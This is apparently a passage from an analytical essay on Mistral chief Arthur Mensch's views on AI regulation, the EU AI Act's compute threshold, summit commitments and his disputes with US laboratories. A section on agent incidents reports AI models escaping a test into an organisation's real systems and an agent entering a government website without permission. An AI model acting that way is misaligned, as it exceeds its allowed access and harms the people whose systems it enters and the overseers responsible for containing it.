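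His own research supports part of this complaint. Chinchilla had beaten a much larger model trained with the same amount of computation, so the number of operations is a poor measure of ability. By the formula 6 × parameters × tokens, training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, took about 6 × 10^23 operations. The AI Act's threshold is 10^25, about 17 times as many. To reach it, a model the size of Mistral 7B would need about 230 trillion tokens, more than 160 times as many as Chinchilla.

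A threshold at this level therefore leaves small models alone, which undermines the argument that rules for models inevitably crush startups. Hacker also thought the measure was weak, but he drew the opposite conclusion from Mensch. Because developers were getting more ability out of smaller models, he feared that too many risky ones would escape the threshold, and he wanted basic safety duties for all foundation models. That trend, which both men could cite, shows that the threshold is crude, but a crude threshold may still be better than none if regulators can revise it and add models below it.

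Hacker cited an estimate that compliance would take roughly 1 per cent of total development costs for a model trained with 10^24 operations, and argued that smaller companies like Mistral could afford that. The percentage can mislead, since some costs, such as legal advice, do not shrink with the model. Mensch's stronger argument, as reported by TubeGraph, was that rules for the technology favour large companies because they can send many lawyers to influence regulators and the bodies that write technical standards. They can have this advantage even when the direct cost of compliance is small. But rules for applications need standards too, and the large companies also make applications, so his preferred law would not remove the advantage.

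### France and the criticism of Mistral's lobbying

The French and German governments had defended their position partly by saying that the law would hurt Mistral. Four months later, Mensch said his company could manage the burden, which makes their claim hard to accept, at least for the final version of the law.

Many critics thought that France was simply protecting a national champion. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) concluded that France, Germany and Italy had opposed rules for foundation models essentially to protect Mistral and its German counterpart Aleph Alpha, both of which had lobbied for broad open-source exceptions. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) described President Emmanuel Macron as openly lobbying for exemptions for open-source companies such as Mistral.

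Mistral had unusually good political access. Cédric O, who led its lobbying, was a cofounder of the company, a close ally of Macron and, until 2022, his digital minister. Meyer reported that Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, argued with O on X, saying that former officeholders should not engage in politics related to their old portfolio. Axel Voss, a German member of the Parliament, objected to the joint paper. He said that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information for others, which was exactly what the Parliament was asking for.

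Mensch gave a different account of who had distorted the law. According to TubeGraph, he said lobbying had turned a text about product safety into one about technology. That describes the change fairly well, but it does not answer the complaint about O, and Mistral was lobbying as hard as anyone.

It is less clear that Mistral was only protecting itself. The October compromise would have put the stricter duties mainly on its American competitors, which Mistral might have welcomed if it had considered only its short-term interests. Either Mensch believed what he said about regulating uses, or he expected Mistral's planned frontier models to fall under the stricter duties soon, or both.

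France had reasons to resist the AI Act beyond the interests of one company. Pouget (2024), in *France’s AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*, wrote that France "almost sank" the act. He attributed this resistance to a fear that governments were using talk of extreme risks to justify barriers that would entrench the dominant American firms. He also warned that other countries would want proof that France was doing more than protecting its own companies.

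### What the AI Act requires

Negotiators reached a deal on the AI Act on the night of 8 to 9 December 2023, and the EU adopted it in 2024. Mensch lost on the principle, because the Act regulates models as well as applications. It sets two levels of duties for what it calls general-purpose AI models.

Every developer of such a model must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. It must also write technical documentation for regulators and give application makers enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. The information for application makers partly addresses the objection that they cannot see into the models they depend on.

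The stricter level applies to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses such risk, although a developer can contest this and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. Developers of such models must evaluate and red-team them, reduce the systemic risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. In December 2023 Hacker believed that only GPT-4 and perhaps a few other models exceeded the threshold.

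Developers of open models need not supply the technical documentation, but they must still produce the copyright policy and the training summary. This exemption does not apply to models that pose systemic risk, so a company must still test its strongest models even if it releases them openly. *Taxonomy to Regulation* nevertheless judged that the open-source exceptions had weakened the law, and blamed France, Germany and Italy.

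The duties have applied since August 2025, with an extra two years for models already on the market by then. The law did not let the Commission fine companies for breaking them until August 2026, when it could begin imposing fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The joint paper of November 2023 had asked that there be no sanctions at first.

The threshold has since become outdated. Experts and EU governments have urged the Commission to update it, but MLex reported in 2026, before enforcement began, that the Commission had not committed to doing so.

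## Later summits and Mensch's charges against the US laboratories, April 2024 to December 2026

In March 2024 Mensch was still arguing about what the law should regulate, but a month later he attacked the beliefs behind the warnings about AI. "The whole AGI rhetoric is about creating God," he told the New York Times, adding that as a strong atheist he did not believe in AGI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Hogg (2024), in *Millennial boss of French OpenAI challenger says tech CEOs’ obsession with AI*, reported his remarks alongside the forecasts of Elon Musk, who expected AI to be smarter than any single human by about the end of 2025, and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, who thought AGI was a few years away.

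Musk's date passed without such a system, so Mensch had some reason to distrust the forecasts. But whether software can do most intellectual work is an engineering question, and a person's view of God has no bearing on it. Mensch made a bold forecast of his own in the same interview, saying that AI would force workers to retrain "not in 10 years but more like in two".

He also told the newspaper that it was not safe to let American competitors set the rules for AI, and that Europe needed a champion like Mistral. He expanded on this before a French Senate committee in May 2024. According to French Tech Journal's *Spotlight Interview*, he described Mistral as an alternative to leaving "the keys to this technology" to the four companies that had captured most of the value of tech over 20 years.

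### Mistral's promises in Seoul and Brussels

The second AI summit took place in Seoul that same month. Sixteen companies, including Mistral, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which went well beyond the unsigned statement from Bletchley. Each company promised to define in advance what level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. They also agreed to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

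Mistral thereby accepted that a developer may have to withhold a model regardless of how its customers intend to use it. Mensch's rule of October 2023 had made application makers responsible for safe distribution and included no such requirement for model developers.

Mistral seems to have missed the deadline, since it was still absent from METR's survey of published policies ten months after the Paris summit. Unlike in 2023, when the British government had not asked it for a policy, Mistral had promised one this time.

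The French government called the Paris meeting an "AI Action Summit" and gave investment more attention than Britain had. Mensch's main announcement at the time was a plan to build a data centre near Paris. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, afterwards called the summit a missed opportunity and asked for more urgency about the risks.

Five months later Mistral asked for more time on the EU's rules too. MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* (2025) reported that Mistral had signed an open letter asking the Commission to pause the law for two years. The Sun (Malaysia) added that the pause would cover the duties for general-purpose models, which were due to start within weeks. The request is hard to reconcile with Mensch's statement in March 2024 that Mistral could manage the burden, but the companies had a fair complaint, because the code of practice meant to explain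 those duties was late.

The Commission did not grant the pause for general-purpose models. Mistral signed the code that summer, but Meta refused. The code's safety chapter requires developers of models with systemic risk to write a safety framework and give it to the EU's AI Office, but not to publish it in full. Mistral may therefore have a framework that outsiders cannot see. Its governance page classifies Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, as a "General Purpose AI Model" and offers documentation for download. That label does not show whether the model is also subject to the stricter duties for systemic risk.

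Mistral has a better record on the safety tools that Mensch promised in 2023. In August 2026 it released Shieldstral, a small open model that application makers can use to detect unsafe text and images. Like the guardrail prompt for Mistral 7B, it protects only those who choose to use it.

### Delhi and "science fiction"

At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Mensch spoke mainly about the concentration of power. According to the Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026), he warned that AI could end up in the hands of a few technology giants, which would gain excessive geopolitical leverage. He urged countries to build their own AI infrastructure. French Tech Journal's *SPECIAL FT WIRE EDITION* reported that he saw such concentration as a threat to democracy as well as to economic sovereignty.

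His sharpest remarks came in an interview with Le Monde and the radio station France Inter on 20 February, during the summit. The interviewers asked about two recent American warnings. Altman had just proposed an international body for AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, because he thought "true superintelligence" might appear within a couple of years. Amodei had published a long essay in January on dangers that included biological weapons. Mensch replied that "these are mostly distraction tactics", according to *CEO of Mistral AI says warnings about extreme risks of artificial intelligence*, and called extreme risks "still science fiction". He said the real danger in the near future was massive influence on how people think and vote, and that the people talking about extreme risks owned the tools for it.

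Political influence is a serious concern, and the governments at Bletchley had listed disinformation among their main worries about frontier AI. But a danger to elections is no evidence against a danger from biological weapons. Mistral's own assistant, Le Chat, could also influence its users in the same way. Mensch would presumably answer that many competing assistants are safer than two or three. That is a good argument about elections, but it does little to address biological weapons, because more developers mean more models that somebody could misuse.

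In 2025, Mensch said instead that the greatest risk was people becoming lazy, according to The Bridge Chronicle's *Mistral AI CEO Sounds Alarm*.

Ifri, a French research institute, brought Mensch together with one of the best-known people on the other side of the AI risk debate, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google and has long warned that AI will outsmart humans. Ifri's *AI and Systemic Risks* announced a dialogue between them on how to anticipate and reduce such risks internationally. The event took place after October 2024, since Ifri introduced Hinton as a Nobel laureate, but there is no published transcript for comparing their answers.

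### From "marketing of fear" to "negligence"

By June 2026 Mensch was describing the warnings as a business strategy. On 10 June, franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026) reported that he had denounced his American competitors' "marketing de la peur" (marketing of fear). He thought OpenAI and Anthropic wanted regulation only to stop others from catching up.

The argument intensified after 12 September, when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay asking the industry to slow the development of its most advanced models. OpenAI and most of the American industry then made similar appeals. Baba Aissa (2026), in *« Dario a raison »*, asked why they had all agreed at that moment. Mensch replied on X on 14 September, telling companies, in effect, that they would face no apocalypse if they kept building their own AI models and systems.

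The next day OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind announced that they were working on a body to oversee AI risks. Mistral sent a statement to the news agency AFP, which has a deal that lets Mistral's chatbot draw on its articles. Boursorama's *Appels à réguler l'IA* (2026) carried the French text, in which Mistral accused some companies of using the period to "renforcer leur position de marché" (strengthen their market position). According to AFP's *Empresa de IA Mistral critica atores que buscam 'fortalecer sua posição'* (2026), Mistral also acknowledged that AI models become powerful actors when they have tools and some freedom to act, and that careless deployment of such agents had caused serious consequences in recent months. It wanted suitable computing infrastructure, proper supervision and a strict separation of access rights.

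Mensch put this more bluntly in an interview with the American broadcaster CNBC on 29 September. He called the American debate "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors", Constantin reported in *'A cover for the negligence'* (2026). He said that agents with many tools "can go and do things that you do not expect", so companies need systems to contain them. Slashdot's *Mistral CEO Says US AI Safety Debate Masks Competitors' 'Negligence'* (2026) quoted more of CNBC's report, including Mensch's remark that Mistral gives its business customers that kind of monitoring.

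There had been many incidents, and it is unclear which ones he meant. In July Anthropic had described three cases in which its Claude models reached the internet during a test and got into an organisation's real systems. In September an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government website without permission. The day before the interview, OpenAI cancelled the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it did not meet the company's safety standards.

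### Three separate claims

Mensch made three claims in these months and tended not to separate them. He said that extreme risks are unreal, that warnings about them serve the leading companies, and that those companies are careless with the systems they already have.

Some evidence supports the claim about self-interest. According to AFP, Anthropic and OpenAI had both confidentially filed to go public at valuations near $1 trillion, and some specialists accused them of seeking publicity. Several technology investors thought Anthropic wanted regulators to freeze a ranking in which it came first. *Anthropic appelle à ralentir la course à l’IA* (Imperatrice, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic was considering a new model a week after Amodei's appeal, to answer the success of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. David Sacks, an adviser to the US president, told the companies to "stop pretending the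 motivation to slow down is purely altruistic". His charge is milder than Mensch's because it allows for mixed motives.

The laboratories' conduct also partly counters Mensch's charge. OpenAI gave up a release and postponed its share sale, citing safety both times. Those would be expensive ways to get publicity, though a company can have several reasons for a delay. Some warnings also come from people who do not stand to gain. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September and accused AI laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Baba Aissa (2026), in *Il démissionne et accuse les géants de l'IA*, reported that Coxon's posts reached tens of millions of people within hours. Coxon agreed with Mensch that the laboratories were reckless, and was alarmed because he thought the danger was real.

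Whether a slowdown would help the leaders depends on its form. A licensing law with high fixed costs could well keep newcomers out. But if only the American companies slowed down, the company trailing them would gain. Slashdot, citing CNBC's report, noted that Mistral has no plans to slow down.

A warning can be both profitable and true. A company that sells smoke alarms profits from the fear of fire, but fire is a real danger. To show that extreme risks are science fiction, Mensch would need evidence about what models can do and how far people can control them. His remarks about his rivals' motives provide no such evidence. Hogg suggested in 2024 that Mensch's wish for light regulation might explain why he dismissed the more worrying possibilities. That possible motive is likewise a reason to check his arguments, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

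His own testimony also counts against the claim that the dangers are fictional. In 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos prompted him to tell a French commission of inquiry that modern models could orchestrate cyberattacks, find vulnerabilities and suggest ways to exploit them. Cyberattacks were one of the frontier risks on the Bletchley agenda. According to The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France against letting Anthropic's Mythos scan military*, he claimed that Mistral's models or Chinese ones could find the same flaws as Mythos. If Mensch was right about Mistral's models, the ability was no longer confined to companies that can monitor every user.

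The charge of negligence is the strongest of the three and the hardest to reconcile with Mensch's earlier views. When a model escapes from a test into somebody's real systems, its developer has failed to contain it, and better separation of access might have prevented that. But in November 2023 he had compared models to the programming language C and written that nothing in their behaviour justified new rules. An agent that can enter a government website without its developer expecting it is hard to describe as a neutral tool like C.

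A few break-ins are far from humanity losing control of AI. At Bletchley, the roundtable on loss of control had been reassured that models needed human prompting and planned poorly. Three years later, Mensch was advertising a model that could work on its own for hours. His description of it was part of the evidence that the group's reasons for reassurance had weakened, though he did not draw that conclusion.

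His remedy also has a gap. Mistral can supply monitoring to the businesses it works with, but anyone who downloads open weights can run an agent without it. Asked about military customers in May 2026, Mensch told AFP that "choices about deployment and usage are not our business". AFP's *Mistral says would not interfere if its AI is used by defence* (2026) put defence at 10 to 15 per cent of Mistral's revenue. His answer is consistent with his position in October 2023, that the customer is responsible for use and the developer for tools. But if careless deployment has grave consequences, as Mistral said in September, a developer that takes no interest in deployment is relying heavily on its customers.

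### Large 4 and the American lead

In June 2026 Mensch wrote, "Today, we do not yet own the best language models," according to The Next Web, though he said the company had constantly reduced the gap. In September he told CNBC that the American lead was "not extremely large" and that Mistral's next model would close it "very significantly".

That model, Mistral Large 4, appeared on 6 October. It has a trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them at a time. Mistral trained it from scratch in about two months on 4,000 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres, according to Franzen's *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (2026). Two days later Mensch told France Inter that the model was a technological leap and that Mistral was only a few months from catching up with the American giants. He again played down apocalyptic risks, according to Journal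 du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026).

Measurements from the same autumn partly support him. On 3 December, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from a set of benchmark scores that the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Large 4 is also an open model, so by this measure it was at least that far behind. In October, before Mistral had published Large 4's weights, Epoch AI estimated that open models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

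So "not extremely large" is a reasonable description if the gap is measured in months. But a laboratory that is a few months behind may need longer than that to catch up, because the leaders keep improving. Both estimates also compare publicly available models, and GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a laboratory may have a newer model it has decided not to release. Mistral's more immediate rivals were in China. Stanciuc (2026), in *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead in open AI*, presented the launch as a contest for the lead among open models. When Mistral released the weights, it claimed first place among open models in coding and defensive security.

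Mistral released Large 4 far more cautiously than Mistral 7B, which it had simply put out as a torrent. It first offered the new model through its own servers, and held back the weights for about three weeks while developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities tested it. This is close to the pre-release testing that the participants at Bletchley had asked for.

It is unclear which authorities took part, or whether any was a government AI safety institute. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that Mistral used the three weeks for extra training, which raised the model's scores in coding and cyber defence. Unless the testers also received the later versions, they examined a somewhat weaker model than the one Mistral published at the end of October. The change matters because finding a flaw to repair it takes much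 the same skill as finding one to attack.

Large 4 may also have brought Mistral under the rules that Mensch opposed in 2023. If each of the 4,000 chips averaged 10^15 operations a second, a plausible rate for this generation, two months of training (about 5 million seconds) took about 2 × 10^25 operations. That is twice the level at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. If the chips averaged half that rate, the total would be almost exactly at the threshold.

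### Whether Mistral is still a startup

Mensch still presents Mistral as a small challenger, and it is small next to its American rivals. The Next Web put its last valuation at about €11.7 billion, against roughly $965 billion for Anthropic. But Mistral is also very different from most of the small companies that complained about the Bletchley guest list. In September 2026 it raised €3 billion in a round led by the chipmaker Samsung, nearly 29 times its launch funding. It owns data centres, sells to Airbus and BMW, and has defence contracts with governments.

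Mistral has also become more selective about what it releases openly. It drew criticism in 2024 when it partnered with Microsoft and released several closed models, although Mensch insisted that the company remained committed to open source (Fortune, 2025). The critics were wrong to see this as a change of plan, because the founders had told investors in 2023 that they would keep their strongest models for negotiated access. Mistral went further than it had promised investors by publishing the weights of its flagship, Large 4, though under its own licence rather than the permissive Apache licence it used for Mistral 7B.

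Mensch's warnings about other companies also tend to favour Mistral's products. In July 2026 he told businesses that closed providers keep their data and compete with them, and Stan (2026) observed in *Mistral CEO* that the pitch led to Mistral's own products. He advised France not to let Mythos scan its army's code, saying the resulting dependency would be almost impossible to reverse. Semafor had meanwhile reported that Mistral was in talks to provide European banks with a cybersecurity model similar to Mythos. The advice may be sound, since a country has good reasons not to show its military software to a foreign company. But Mistral, too, was now selling protection against a danger its chief executive had described to the authorities.
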